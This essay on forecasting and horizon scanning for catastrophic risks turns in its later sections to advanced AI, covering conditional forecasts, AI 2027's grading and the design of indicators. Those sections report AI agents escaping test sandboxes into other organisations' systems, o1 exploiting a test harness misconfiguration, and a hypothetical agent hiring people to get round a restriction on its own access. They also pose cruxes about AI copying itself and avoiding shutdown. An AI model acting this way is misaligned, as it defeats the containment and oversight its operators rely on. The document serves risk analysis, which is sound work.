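VOI = H(p) − q H(p₁) − (1 − q) H(p₀),

where *H* is entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty:

H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x).

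Entropy is 1 when a probability is 50% and 0 when it is 0% or 100%. McCaslin and colleagues average how far each answer would move the forecaster's probability, which gives the expected reduction in entropy. They then divide this by H(p), the reduction expected from an indicator that would settle the matter completely. The result is the share of the forecaster's uncertainty that the indicator is expected to remove.

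One superforecaster put the risk of extinction at 0.1%. This person thought that the event about frozen money and blocked votes had only a 0.5% chance of happening, but that it would raise the risk to 10%. The probabilities have to be consistent, so the risk if the event does not happen is

p₀ = (0.001 − 0.005 × 0.1) / 0.995 ≈ 0.05%.

The value of information is then

0.01141 − 0.005 × 0.46900 − 0.995 × 0.00623 ≈ 0.0029,

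which is 25% of the maximum of 0.01141.

The table compares this answer with three invented ones from people who also start at 0.1%.

| Chance of the indicator | Risk if it happens | Risk if it does not | Share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (the real answer) | 10% | 0.05% | 25% |
| 40% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 4% |
| 40% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.001% | 10% | 0.0999% | 0.05% |

An unlikely indicator can therefore be more useful than a likely one if it would change the forecaster's mind enough. But forecasters will learn almost nothing by watching for an event that is almost certain not to happen. McCaslin and colleagues noticed that their interviewees often proposed dramatic, unlikely events instead of duller, more likely ones.

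### How much better the questions were

The researchers compared 13 of the interview questions with ten popular AI questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten platform questions. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times more informative, a statistically significant difference (p = .025). Among questions resolving later, they were on average 11 times more informative, but that difference was not statistically significant.

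Much of the advantage depends on a few strong opinions. The question about frozen money and blocked votes scored 3.55% on average, the highest of those resolving by 2030. The forecaster in the worked example gave it 25%, while the other seven averaged about 0.5%. Without that one answer, the average for all the interview questions resolving by 2030 would fall by about a third but would still be well above that of the platform questions.

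The comparison also favoured the interview questions because most of them had done well in an earlier round of scoring, while the researchers had chosen the platform questions for their popularity. As a check, the researchers included two interview questions picked at random from the lower-scoring half. Superforecasters gave these average scores of 0.02% and 0.26%, no better than the best platform questions, which scored 0.28% and 0.27%. Some of the advantage may therefore come from the filtering rather than the interviews. A fairer test would apply the same filter to all 265 AI questions the researchers collected from platforms, then compare the best from each source.

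Many popular questions on the platforms matter in themselves rather than as signs of something else, so McCaslin and colleagues do not claim that the platforms perform badly. But the interviews also produced a different mix of subjects, including more on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend).

| Subject | Interview questions | Platform questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI's abilities and investment in AI | 36% | 48% |
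| Society, politics and the economy | 24% | 33% |
| Alignment | 20% | 12% |
| Harm caused by AI | 20% | 7% |

This is some of the best evidence that forecasting platforms neglect certain dangers. One member of the team also compared 31 of the interviewees' ideas about alignment with existing platform questions, and judged that only two were wholly or mostly covered. However, 13 of the 21 experts put the risk of extinction above 10%, so their desire for more questions about harm is not surprising. Less worried experts might have found different gaps.

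### What eight forecasters can establish

The study had too few forecasters to rank individual questions reliably, and none of the differences between questions' average scores was statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts also disagreed about which questions mattered. Of the 13 questions that both groups rated, superforecasters ranked one about whether small groups could soon make an extinction-level pathogen fourth, while experts ranked it twelfth. On average, the superforecasters put the risk of extinction at 0.25% and the experts put it at 17%, so it is hard to tell whether they disagreed about the questions because of their different skills or their different views of the risk.

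Conditional forecasts are also hard to make. Some forecasters at first gave impossible answers. Someone who puts the total risk at 0.1% cannot also believe that an indicator has a 5% chance and would raise the risk to 10%, because that route alone would contribute

0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5%.

The survey software asked people to correct such answers, but consistent numbers can still be wrong. Several months after the main survey, seven of the superforecasters estimated the risk again while working through combinations of four indicators. Two roughly quadrupled their estimates, and the group's average rose from 0.25% to 0.94%. News during those months may explain the change, or the forecasters may have thought more carefully. The change was larger than the effect most of the indicators were expected to have.

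A more basic limit is that the value of information depends on what forecasters believe. A high score means they expect the answer to change their minds, but it doesn't show that the answer should. If all eight forecasters wrongly think that a laboratory technique has nothing to do with pandemics, every question about it will score zero. McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking forecasters for new estimates once the first questions resolve in 2030. This would test how well they predicted their own changes of mind, but it would not reveal the true risk of extinction.

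### Integrated strategic forecasting

In 2026, researchers at RAND and Metaculus combined scenarios, question clusters and the value of information in one process, which they call integrated strategic forecasting. It has five steps:

1. Project managers agree with policy-makers on the topic, the period and what the results are for.
2. Experts develop scenarios, break them into driving forces and observable signals, and turn the signals into resolvable questions. They keep the questions with the highest value of information.
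3. The team arranges the questions on a map that links each one to its signal and driving force.
4. Forecasters' probabilities and reasons feed back into the scenarios. If a question resolves in a surprising way or contradicts an important assumption, the team re-examines the scenarios and how it broke them down.
5. The team briefs policy-makers on the revised scenarios, at a time that fits their planning, and repeats the process.

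The return to the scenarios in the fourth step is important because planners may find that they need a new one. Suppose they have built four scenarios for cloud laboratories, based on whether checks on customers are strict or careless and whether there are few firms or many. They ask forecasters whether hospitals will run more remote experiments than all commercial firms by 2028. The forecasters give this a 3% chance, and it happens. The planners then need to add a scenario rather than shift probability among the existing four, because all four assume that firms run the laboratories.

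The team would need to decide in advance how surprising an answer has to be to justify rewriting the scenarios. If it asks 50 questions about events that each have a 10% chance, about five of those events should happen even if every forecast is perfect. Rewriting the scenarios after each one would mean reacting to chance. A better reason would be a group of surprises that all point the same way, or a single event that was supposed to be impossible in every scenario.

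The process is a proposal that RAND and Metaculus describe as exploratory, though some of its parts have evidence behind them, including the conditional trees study and the intelligence tournaments. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) more modestly suggests that intelligence analysts add forecasting to methods they already use, such as scenario planning and teams that argue an opponent's case. That might be easier to introduce, since analysts would not have to adopt a new system all at once.

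### Sentinel's weekly warnings

Sentinel, a small group that looks for signs of large-scale catastrophe, combines scanning and forecasting every week. Its software goes through millions of news items, and language models pick out those that seem most important. Forecasters then discuss these items, estimate the probabilities of some possible consequences, and publish the results in a newsletter.

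Sentinel's forecasters can estimate the probability of a risk within days of a worrying report, much faster than a conventional scan. The 2020 bioengineering scan, for example, took several months.

The language models have to discard nearly every item they scan. If they scanned 2 million items in a week and wrongly kept only one harmless item in a thousand, the forecasters would still have about 2,000 false alarms to read. A stricter filter would lose more real warnings.

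Sentinel could test its filter by adding invented but realistic warnings to the stream and counting how many reach the forecasters. Real warnings from the past would be a less reliable test, because the language models may have been trained on text that describes what happened next. Checking a random sample of the discarded items would not help much either. If the filter had missed 100 important items out of 2 million, a person who read 1,000 discarded ones would have only about a 5% chance of finding any.

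Because Sentinel is a working practice rather than an experiment, nobody has compared it with a group that reads the news without language models or without giving probabilities. Sentinel lists staff, money and distribution among its bottlenecks. It also describes its emergency response team, which is meant to act on the dangers the forecasters find, as "somewhat inactive", so an early warning can reach the newsletter when nobody is ready to respond.

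### Scenarios that guide a scan

All these methods move from broad issues or scenarios towards questions. Rowe, Wright and Derbyshire, in *Enhancing horizon scanning by utilizing pre-developed scenarios*, suggest using scenarios earlier, to decide what scanners should look for. They reviewed 22 studies that discussed or illustrated combining scenarios with scanning, and found that only six gave any detail on how to identify "weak signals", which are small, ambiguous signs of a change that could become important. Much of the other advice was to scan widely and ask varied people.

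In the "backwards logic method", participants list their organisation's objectives, then imagine extremely good and extremely bad results for each one. They work backwards to find a chain of causes that could produce each result, look for other chains that could lead to the same result, and ask whether the result could be even more extreme. Finally, they take the earliest event in each chain as a flag for the scanners to watch.

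A British university tried this while Britain was preparing to leave the European Union. One bad result the participants considered was a large financial loss. In one chain, a poor rating in a new government assessment of teaching put off students, while stricter immigration policy reduced the number from overseas. In another, negotiations with the EU broke down and the government fell. Labour then won an election, abolished tuition fees and gave universities too little money to replace them. The participants realised that this could bankrupt many universities. They chose a stalemate in the negotiations as one of the flags, and decided that universities should already be lobbying Labour about funding.

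The flag appeared when a stalemate over leaving the EU led to an election in December 2019, but the Conservatives won easily and tuition fees stayed. Many English universities were still running deficits by 2025, largely because inflation had reduced the value of government-capped fees and fewer overseas students were coming. The participants had foreseen the fall in overseas students in their first chain. They were right to worry about universities' finances, but a scanner who watched only the chain about Labour would have relaxed after the election and missed these causes.

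Rowe and colleagues also apply the method to a British bank that, at the end of 2007, was considering mortgages lasting several generations. They think that asking the bank's managers to imagine a collapse in house prices would have led them to watch for borrowers who could not make their payments. It may well have, but the example relies on hindsight, because in 2007 the managers might have listed a dozen other disasters that never happened.

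Guiding a scan this way could make it less dependent on recent news. It could also narrow the search, because people who have spent a day on a few scenarios may ignore signs that fit none of them. An organiser could give half the scanners a list of flags and let the other half search freely, then use the comparison with rejected issues to see which half chose better. Rowe and colleagues accept that some important futures may leave no trace in the present, so their method would miss them. For those, they recommend limiting the damage that any surprise could do, which is sensible whether or not a scan has found anything.

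### Questions written by AI

Writing forecasting questions takes a lot of time, and AI can now do much of it. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) gave language models 2,500 pieces of text, mostly news articles and forecasts of companies' revenue. AI agents searched the web and drafted several questions from each text, and other agents made the wording precise. Further agents rejected questions that were trivial, ambiguous or hard to resolve, leaving 1,499 of the 14,073 questions.

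A human expert checked 100 of these questions after they had resolved and found that three had no valid answer. From this, Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 96% of the questions were sound, compared with about 92% on Metaculus, where people write the questions. The AI agents that worked out the answers were right about 95% of the time. Forecasters who read another sample accepted only about three-quarters of the questions, called 17% trivial or uninteresting and rejected 8% as flawed.

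The surviving questions covered subjects such as regulation, court cases, the war in Gaza and hurricanes. Bosse and colleagues acknowledge that starting from news favours current affairs over science and technology. But the method can start from any text, so a scan panel could use its own issues. At the same rate, the 83 issues on the 2020 bioengineering scan's long list would produce about 470 drafts and 50 finished questions. The real number might be lower, because all the test questions had to resolve within about three months, while a question about cloud laboratories may need years. The filter also keeps only questions that are almost certain to resolve clearly, so it could remove questions about the newest and vaguest dangers first.

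A well-worded question can still be uninformative. Dai and colleagues tested whether eight language models could choose informative ones. For each of 293 questions on Polymarket, a prediction market, a model read up to ten news articles and proposed an indicator that should resolve within a 30-day period. Another AI system determined whether and when the indicator had resolved. The researchers then compared the market's average price in the 24 hours before that moment with the price in the 24 hours after, and treated a larger change as evidence of a more informative indicator.

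Prices move for many reasons unrelated to an indicator, but this measure counts every move as information. A change from 50% to 55% adds about 0.007 to the indicator's score, whatever caused it. The researchers therefore compared the models with a baseline that used random timing. The best models beat it only narrowly, and the weaker ones did not clearly beat it.

This result is disappointing for anyone hoping to automate the whole process, but it may not last. The models' scores correlated strongly with their general ability (0.90), so newer models will probably do better. Indicators from the higher-scoring models also made other forecasters' predictions more accurate on average. However, the test suits questions with an active market and weekly news, not dangers that only a few scientists have noticed, which have no market price to move.

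### Missing routes and the cost of finding them

A tree of excellent questions can still leave out the route by which the harm happens, so people may feel safer than they should if none of its indicators appears. McCaslin and colleagues' forecasters partly allowed for this. Seven of them considered four leading indicators together and estimated that if none of the four happened, the risk of extinction would fall to about 30% of its current level, which left some risk for routes the indicators didn't cover.

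That remainder is worth asking for every time. A team that puts it at 2% is claiming that its tree covers almost every route, which should prompt somebody to look for missing routes. The fault-tree experiment suggests that people usually underestimate the remainder. As a partial remedy, Rowe and colleagues recommend having knowledgeable outsiders rate the same causes as the organisation's own staff. If outsiders consider a cause far more important and uncertain than insiders do, the organisation may have found a blind spot. The comparison can only cover causes that somebody has named, so it works best if the outsiders also suggest some.

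Covering more routes takes more work. At 20 minutes per question, eight forecasters would need 200 hours to rate all 75 interview questions. McCaslin and colleagues therefore used the one-minute ratings to shorten the list, but this method was unreliable. It eliminated a question about AI systems causing more than a million deaths and governments failing to respond well. When the researchers later restored the question, it received the highest average score from the superforecasters, though again mainly because of one person's strong opinion. The researchers had also asked colleagues to predict which questions the worried experts would find informative, but the predictions were poor for questions resolving by 2030.

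Combining indicators takes even more work. Four yes-or-no indicators make 16 combinations, and ten make 1,024, so a project can't ask forecasters about every branch of a large tree. For future projects, McCaslin and colleagues suggest shorter interviews, one or two finished questions from each, and more help from language models. A scan panel with a small budget could write two or three questions for each of its top issues and spend the remaining time asking people outside the panel what those questions miss.

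## Using both methods on advanced AI

Some of the earliest organised attempts to anticipate the misuse of AI were qualitative. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), by Brundage, Avin and 24 colleagues, described ways in which criminals, terrorists and governments might misuse AI within about five years. CSER, which led the 2020 bioengineering scan, was one of the institutions behind it. The report did not rank the dangers or give probabilities, so it is closer to a collection of short scenarios than to a full horizon scan.

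### The 2018 warnings

| Warning in 2018 | What has happened since |
|---|---|
| Criminals imitate people's voices and faces | In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup sent fraudsters about $25 million after a video call with fake colleagues |
| Attackers automate hacking | In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its AI for most of the work in an attack on about 30 organisations |
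| Propagandists use fake recordings and targeted messages | In January 2024 a fake recording of President Biden urged New Hampshire voters to skip a primary, but nobody has shown that such fakes decided a national election |
| Terrorists kill people with drones or domestic robots | Armed drones have spread widely, but nobody has reported an attack like the report's scenario of a cleaning robot carrying a bomb |
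| Attackers make self-driving cars crash | Researchers have fooled cars' vision systems in experiments, but nobody has reported a mass attack |

The paper's subjects were well chosen, but its timing was less accurate. The five years it covered ended in early 2023, before the Arup fraud and the hacking campaign, although thieves had already used a cloned voice to steal about €220,000 from a British energy company in 2019. Some of the subjects were also easy to foresee. Islamic State was already dropping explosives from drones by 2017, and face-swapped videos were circulating online by the end of that year.

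The report's main scenarios left out an important risk, AI that helps people make biological weapons. In 2025 both OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their safeguards because they could no longer rule out that their newest models could provide such help. The report also deliberately excluded harm that nobody intends. That was a reasonable way to keep the project manageable, but a reader who treated the report as a full list of AI dangers would have missed a large part of them.

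### A story with checkable claims

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) tried to write a scenario that people could later check against events. It begins in mid-2025 and introduces a fictional company, OpenBrain, late that year. AI takes over the company's coding early in 2027 and becomes far more capable than any human by the end of the year. They stated that their goal was predictive accuracy, whereas scenario planners usually say that they are not predicting anything. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

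The story follows the path they considered most likely. They later explained that 2027 was their most likely single year for AGI, but that their median dates were somewhat later. Someone can give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still think there is a 60% chance that AGI will arrive later.

*Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026), written by two of the scenario's authors, concludes that measurable quantities had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

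| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| The leading company's annualised revenue reaches $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| The leading company's value reaches $500 billion in June 2025 | October 2025 |
| The leading company is three to nine months ahead of its rivals | Zero to two months |

The authors use the pace to adjust their dates. The story has 21 months between its publication in April 2025 and the start of 2027, when AI begins to improve very rapidly. At 65% of the pace, this takes

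21 / 0.65 ≈ 32 months,

which moves the start of the rapid improvement to late 2027. But the figure of 65% depends on how they average. Grouping the predictions by category gives 58% to 66%, while treating each one separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, mainly because seven of the 15 are about computing power. At 58% the rapid improvement would start around April 2028, and at 84% around May 2027. The authors prefer the grouped figure because they consider computing power a less direct sign of progress than what AI can do. That is sensible, but they chose the weights after seeing the results.

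They graded the story again in the summer. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) puts the pace at roughly 70% to 90%. Part of the rise may come from dropping older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, where progress had been slow. They were pleased with the story's section on early 2026, which is about the automation of coding, but considered the section on mid-2026 more of a miss. In the story, the Chinese government has by then merged the country's AI projects and made computing power a priority, but they saw no sign of this.

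A single figure for pace cannot capture that kind of mistake, because it measures only how fast events follow the story's path, and the Chinese government may never do what the story describes. Different parts of the story have also moved at different speeds. *AI 2027 tracker* (2026), an outside scorecard, notes that an Anthropic model found thousands of unknown software flaws about a year before AI does so in the story, even though general progress was behind the story's schedule.

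The scorecard lists 53 predictions and counts 27 of them, or 51%, as confirmed, ahead or on track. Four are behind, and the other 22 are still emerging or too early to test. If those 22 are excluded, the share rises to 27 of 31, or 87%. Neither percentage is a forecasting score, because the authors did not attach a probability to each claim, and many of the claims were likely anyway. They concede, for example, that their description of how companies train AI was already true when they published it.

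FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) reports that one of the forecasters who worked on the scenario's timelines found many details had come "scarily close" to reality. The forecaster added that a story is hard to evaluate because nobody can measure how many details were right. Publishing a probability beside each checkable sentence would let readers enjoy the story and still score its predictions in the normal way.

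### Twenty-two people who disagreed about catastrophe

Forecasters who disagree about the distant future can also look for nearer events that would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes one such attempt, the adversarial collaboration mentioned earlier. The project ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023 and brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the typical worried participant spent 31.

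The worried and sceptical groups disagreed about whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20% during the project, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Only part of this small change resulted from the discussions. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously.

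Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap. The participants therefore looked for "cruxes", questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change someone's estimate. The table shows the median probability of catastrophe that each group expected to give if a question resolved "yes" and if it resolved "no".

| Event by 2030 | Worried group, yes / no | Sceptics, yes / no |
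|---|---|---|
| An evaluator finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down | 25% / 23% | 1% / 0.1% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their own risk estimates | 6% / 32% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more | 28% / 17% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 40% / 19% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
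| Superforecasters become over 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 25% / 25% | 0.75% / 0.19% |

Learning the answer to the evaluator question would do the most to bring the two sides together, but the effect would be small. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that it would shrink the gap between the typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average, or by about 5%. Even if the answer were "yes", the sceptics would be at 1% and the worried group at 25%.

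Some of this is unavoidable, because conditional forecasts have to be consistent. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to any event that would raise their estimate to 1%. The sceptics gave the evaluator's finding a 1% chance, while the worried group gave it 25%.

For each group, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. This is understandable, since respected colleagues would presumably have a reason, but it is not much help to a scanner, who needs to know what the reason would be. Several subjects that get a lot of public attention were useless as cruxes. The median member of each group would not change their estimate at all if American economic growth averaged 4% a year, if the US government required companies to test AI systems before release, or if AI became a partisan issue.

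The two sides' forecasts were closer over a longer period. When asked how likely a wider set of disasters was over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population and very low well-being, the worried group gave a median of 40% and the sceptics 30%. They mostly disagreed about timing. The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

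A gap this large matters less for some decisions than for others. One participant saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1% chance and a 25% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity, because both are far too high. That argument is convincing for precautions that take little money or effort, but less so for a long halt to AI development, which might be justified at 25% but not at 0.12%.

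### Why AI is hard for both methods

Small changes of definition can move a forecast about AI by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. That is a gap of 69 years between two milestones that might be expected to arrive fairly close together. Both dates were earlier than in the previous survey, the first by 13 years and the second by 48. A scan panel faces the same difficulty with a heading such as "loss of control", which one member may read as a single agent ignoring an instruction and another as the end of human government.

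Sarma and colleagues also point out that forecasters have few resolved long-range questions about AI to check their accuracy against. Benchmarks provide short-range questions, but models often reach the top of a leading benchmark within two years of its release. A question about a benchmark score in 2030 may therefore stop being interesting in 2028.

Expertise is scarce as well. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to estimate the risks of advanced AI. The code of practice under the European Union's AI Act asks companies to use "state of the art" methods for this, but experts do not agree on what those are. Nuclear engineers can list the pumps and valves that might fail in a reactor and combine their failure rates, but nobody can make such a list for an AI system that can attempt almost any task in almost any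 setting.

Jackson and colleagues discuss Bayesian networks, diagrams in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. An event with five possible causes, each of which is either present or absent, needs

2⁵ = 32

separate probabilities, and the researchers warn that it is difficult to get well-calibrated estimates of them from experts. They also describe a way to search for hazards that does not start from familiar stories. Assessors go through a fixed classification of what an AI system can do, what it knows, what it has access to and which parts of society it could affect, and ask how each might lead to harm. This should make a search less dependent on what has been in the news, although the classification can have gaps too.

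The people who know most about the newest models generally work for the companies that make them. Sarma and colleagues want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose future they predict, so panels have to choose between knowledge and independence. A reasonable compromise would be to let company staff nominate issues and explain the evidence, but have outsiders do the scoring.

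Finally, AI changes so fast that an annual scan can be out of date before the next one starts. By April 2026, according to FutureSearch, the length of software task that AI could complete was doubling about every four months. At that rate it grows by a factor of

2^(12/4) = 8

in a year. Opinions can reverse just as quickly. Kokotajlo's median date for AI that outperforms the best programmers slipped to late 2029 by January 2026, then moved about a year and a half closer by April. A panel that met once a year, in January, would have recorded the more relaxed view shortly before he abandoned it.

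### Forecasts as a way to structure scenarios

Given these problems, Sarma and colleagues advise governments to treat forecasts of AGI as tools for structuring scenarios instead of planning around a single date. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is, and they think governments should prepare for the early arrival of AGI in the same way. (Language models drafted most of the RAND report, under the direction of human researchers who checked and revised it.)

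The comparison with military planning is useful but limited. Armies do not prepare equally for every imaginable war, but choose based on some view of which are likely. Forecasts can help planners decide which scenarios to spend money on, even if the forecasts cannot identify which one will happen.

The RAND researchers also recommend triggers, observable events after which planners must reconsider their assumptions. They suggest two: AI systems completing several-week software projects without human help, and AI carrying out more than half of AI research. Either would be evidence against scenarios in which AGI is still far off. Different policies should have different triggers. For example, AI capabilities might trigger safety rules, while signs of job losses could trigger help for workers.

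Their second trigger would be hard to use as it stands. Two people with complete knowledge of a laboratory could disagree about whether AI did 40% or 60% of its research, depending on whether they counted hours, experiments or ideas, so the trigger fails the clairvoyance test. Most of the evidence would also be inside companies that might not want to share it. A planner would need to narrow the trigger to something like the share of a company's accepted code changes that no person wrote or edited, and get companies to report that figure.

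Sarma and colleagues add that forecasts would be more useful if they were conditional on a decision. A minister can do little with a single forecast of a 20% chance of a serious accident, but could compare a 20% chance if the law stays the same with a 12% chance if companies must report near misses. The second number is harder to check because only one of the two policies will happen. The minister should also ask the forecasters whether the law itself would lower the risk, or whether they expect governments to pass it only if the world is already more careful.

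### A test case from 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had left test environments and entered other organisations' computer systems. Earlier scenarios and forecasting questions covered this possibility to very different degrees.

Brundage and colleagues warned about automated hacking in 2018, but only by people with bad intentions, so their report doesn't cover the incidents. Kokotajlo and colleagues came closer with a story in which a safety team finds in January 2027 that a model could hack into servers, copy itself and avoid detection if it somehow escaped and wanted to survive. Judged strictly, they foresaw AI good enough at hacking to escape but not an escape during testing, since nobody in that passage discovers a model that has got out.

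Forecasters had answered more specific questions. In December 2024, 29 of them gave a 5% chance that somebody would report an AI system independently gaining unauthorised access to another computer system before 2025 (Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access* (2024)). Only three weeks remained before the deadline, and the question resolved "no". Traders on a version with a 2033 deadline, Manifold's *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access*, at one point put the chance at 88%. Forecasters had therefore thought of the danger and considered it likely to occur by 2033.

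They were less accurate about timing. Metaculus' *When will an AI gain unauthorized access to other systems* (2025) asks when an AI will first gain unauthorised access to systems outside its designated environment. The 14 forecasters' median answer was July 2028, and they gave only a 25% chance that it would happen before 30 January 2027. On a plain reading of the question, the 2026 incidents count, so this was another case of people underestimating the speed of AI progress. But 14 forecasters is a small group, and an outcome given a 25% chance is not very surprising.

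Manifold's *Will an AI system autonomously access restricted high-risk systems or data* would probably exclude what happened. It requires a deployed system, "not just a lab demo", and a target that is restricted because misuse could cause serious harm, such as the controls of a power grid. An agent under test is not clearly deployed, and an ordinary company's servers may not be restricted for that reason. The deployment condition was presumably meant to exclude staged demonstrations, and it seems to have been written without considering a test in which the agent reaches a real company.

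The evaluator question from the adversarial collaboration would not resolve "yes" either. An evaluator would have to conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory, and an agent can break into a company without showing all three abilities. Rosenberg and colleagues had anticipated a related problem. When people estimate how they would react to an event, those who fear AI tend to imagine an alarming version, while sceptics tend to imagine one that only technically fits the wording. Both groups could therefore see the 2026 incidents as confirming their views.

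Even the word "independently" is open to dispute. If a person sets an agent a hacking exercise and the agent breaks into a real company to complete it, one judge may say that it acted independently because nobody told it to attack that company, while another may say that it was following instructions. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports similar doubts about whether the AI Act covers models that escape from testing. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies in December.

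A scanner could have noticed an early sign two years before. In September 2024 OpenAI reported that its model o1 had been given a hacking exercise whose target failed to start. The model found a misconfigured part of the test's own software and used it to get the answer. It stayed within the test system and did no harm, but the incident could have prompted a panel to ask what would happen when more capable agents treated the limits of a test as another obstacle to get around.

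The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* matches the 2026 incidents to warning indicators, including a system pursuing a goal in ways its designers did not intend. The title is fair because many people had described such behaviour beforehand. But it is much easier to match an event to an indicator afterwards, and only a record made in advance can show who expected what.

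### A worked cycle

A panel and a group of forecasters could turn this experience into a regular process. The probabilities and results below are invented. Suppose that in January 2027 a scan panel nominates a vague concern, "AI agents are getting out of control". Before scoring it, the panel writes down how it expects an agent to cause harm. In its account, an agent doing an ordinary task gets round a restriction, enters another organisation's systems, and causes damage before anyone notices. The panel also keeps a record of the issues it rejects.

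The panel then writes indicators for the coming year:

- **Entry.** At least three companies state publicly that an AI agent entered another organisation's system without that organisation's permission, and that no person had told it to enter that system. Incidents during testing count.
- **Slow detection.** In at least one such case, the company took more than seven days to notice.
- **Damage.** At least one such case interrupts a hospital, bank or public utility for more than 24 hours.
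- **Something else.** A named panel of security researchers decides that an AI agent caused serious harm in a way that none of the other indicators describes.

The first indicator settles the two disputes from the test case by including tests and by defining what the agent did on its own. It still depends on companies publishing such incidents. If they stopped, it would resolve "no" and the danger would seem to have passed. The panel should therefore use a second source, possibly the OECD's incident monitor. Its entry *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security* (2026) classes such events as AI incidents even where the attacks did no damage. AI generates the reasoning behind that classification, so people should make the final decision.

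Forecasters next estimate how likely each indicator is and how much it would change their forecast of a larger danger, that before 2032 an AI agent will cause at least $1 billion of damage without instructions. Their initial forecast of that danger is 10%. The last column shows each indicator's value of information, as in the conditional trees study.

| Indicator | Chance in 2027 | Larger danger if yes | Larger danger if no | Share of uncertainty removed |
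|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | 60% | 13% | 5.5% | 2% |
| Slow detection | 25% | 22% | 6% | 7% |
| Damage | 5% | 50% | 7.9% | 9% |

Further break-ins would be the least informative of the three indicators because forecasters already expect them, even though they would make the most news. The panel should spend more of its effort finding out how quickly companies notice break-ins. The panel and the participating companies also agree that if the slow-detection indicator resolves "yes", the companies will let an outside auditor inspect their agents' activity records within 60 days.

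Because AI changes quickly, the forecasters update their estimates every month, and the panel holds a short scan every three months. By the end of the year, agents have entered other systems at four companies, one of which took 19 days to notice, and no essential service has failed. The forecasters raise their estimate of the larger danger from 10% to 20%. They had also given "something else" a 15% chance, and the security researchers report serious harm of a kind nobody had listed, in which an agent hired people online to get round a restriction on its own access.

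In its scan, the panel now replaces "AI agents are getting out of control" with two narrower issues, slow detection and agents that act through hired people. It writes new indicators for both and asks people outside the panel what else an agent could do through other people.

Before the cycle starts, its organisers should publish what would count as failure:

1. **The forecasters are too sure that the list is complete.** Suppose they give "something else" a 5% chance every year. If they are right, it should happen in two or more of the next three years less than 1% of the time, so two such surprises would be strong evidence against them.
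2. **The questions do not track the concern.** Outside judges read each year's incidents without seeing how the questions resolved, and decide whether the danger has grown. If their verdict contradicts the indicators two years in a row, the panel has chosen the wrong indicators.
3. **The forecasts add nothing.** Over 40 or more questions, the forecasters score no better than a simple rule that repeats the previous quarter's figures.
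4. **The panel's choices add nothing.** After several years, the issues it rejected have proved as harmful as the ones it published.
5. **Nobody acts.** The slow-detection indicator resolves "yes", 60 days pass, and no auditor has seen the records.
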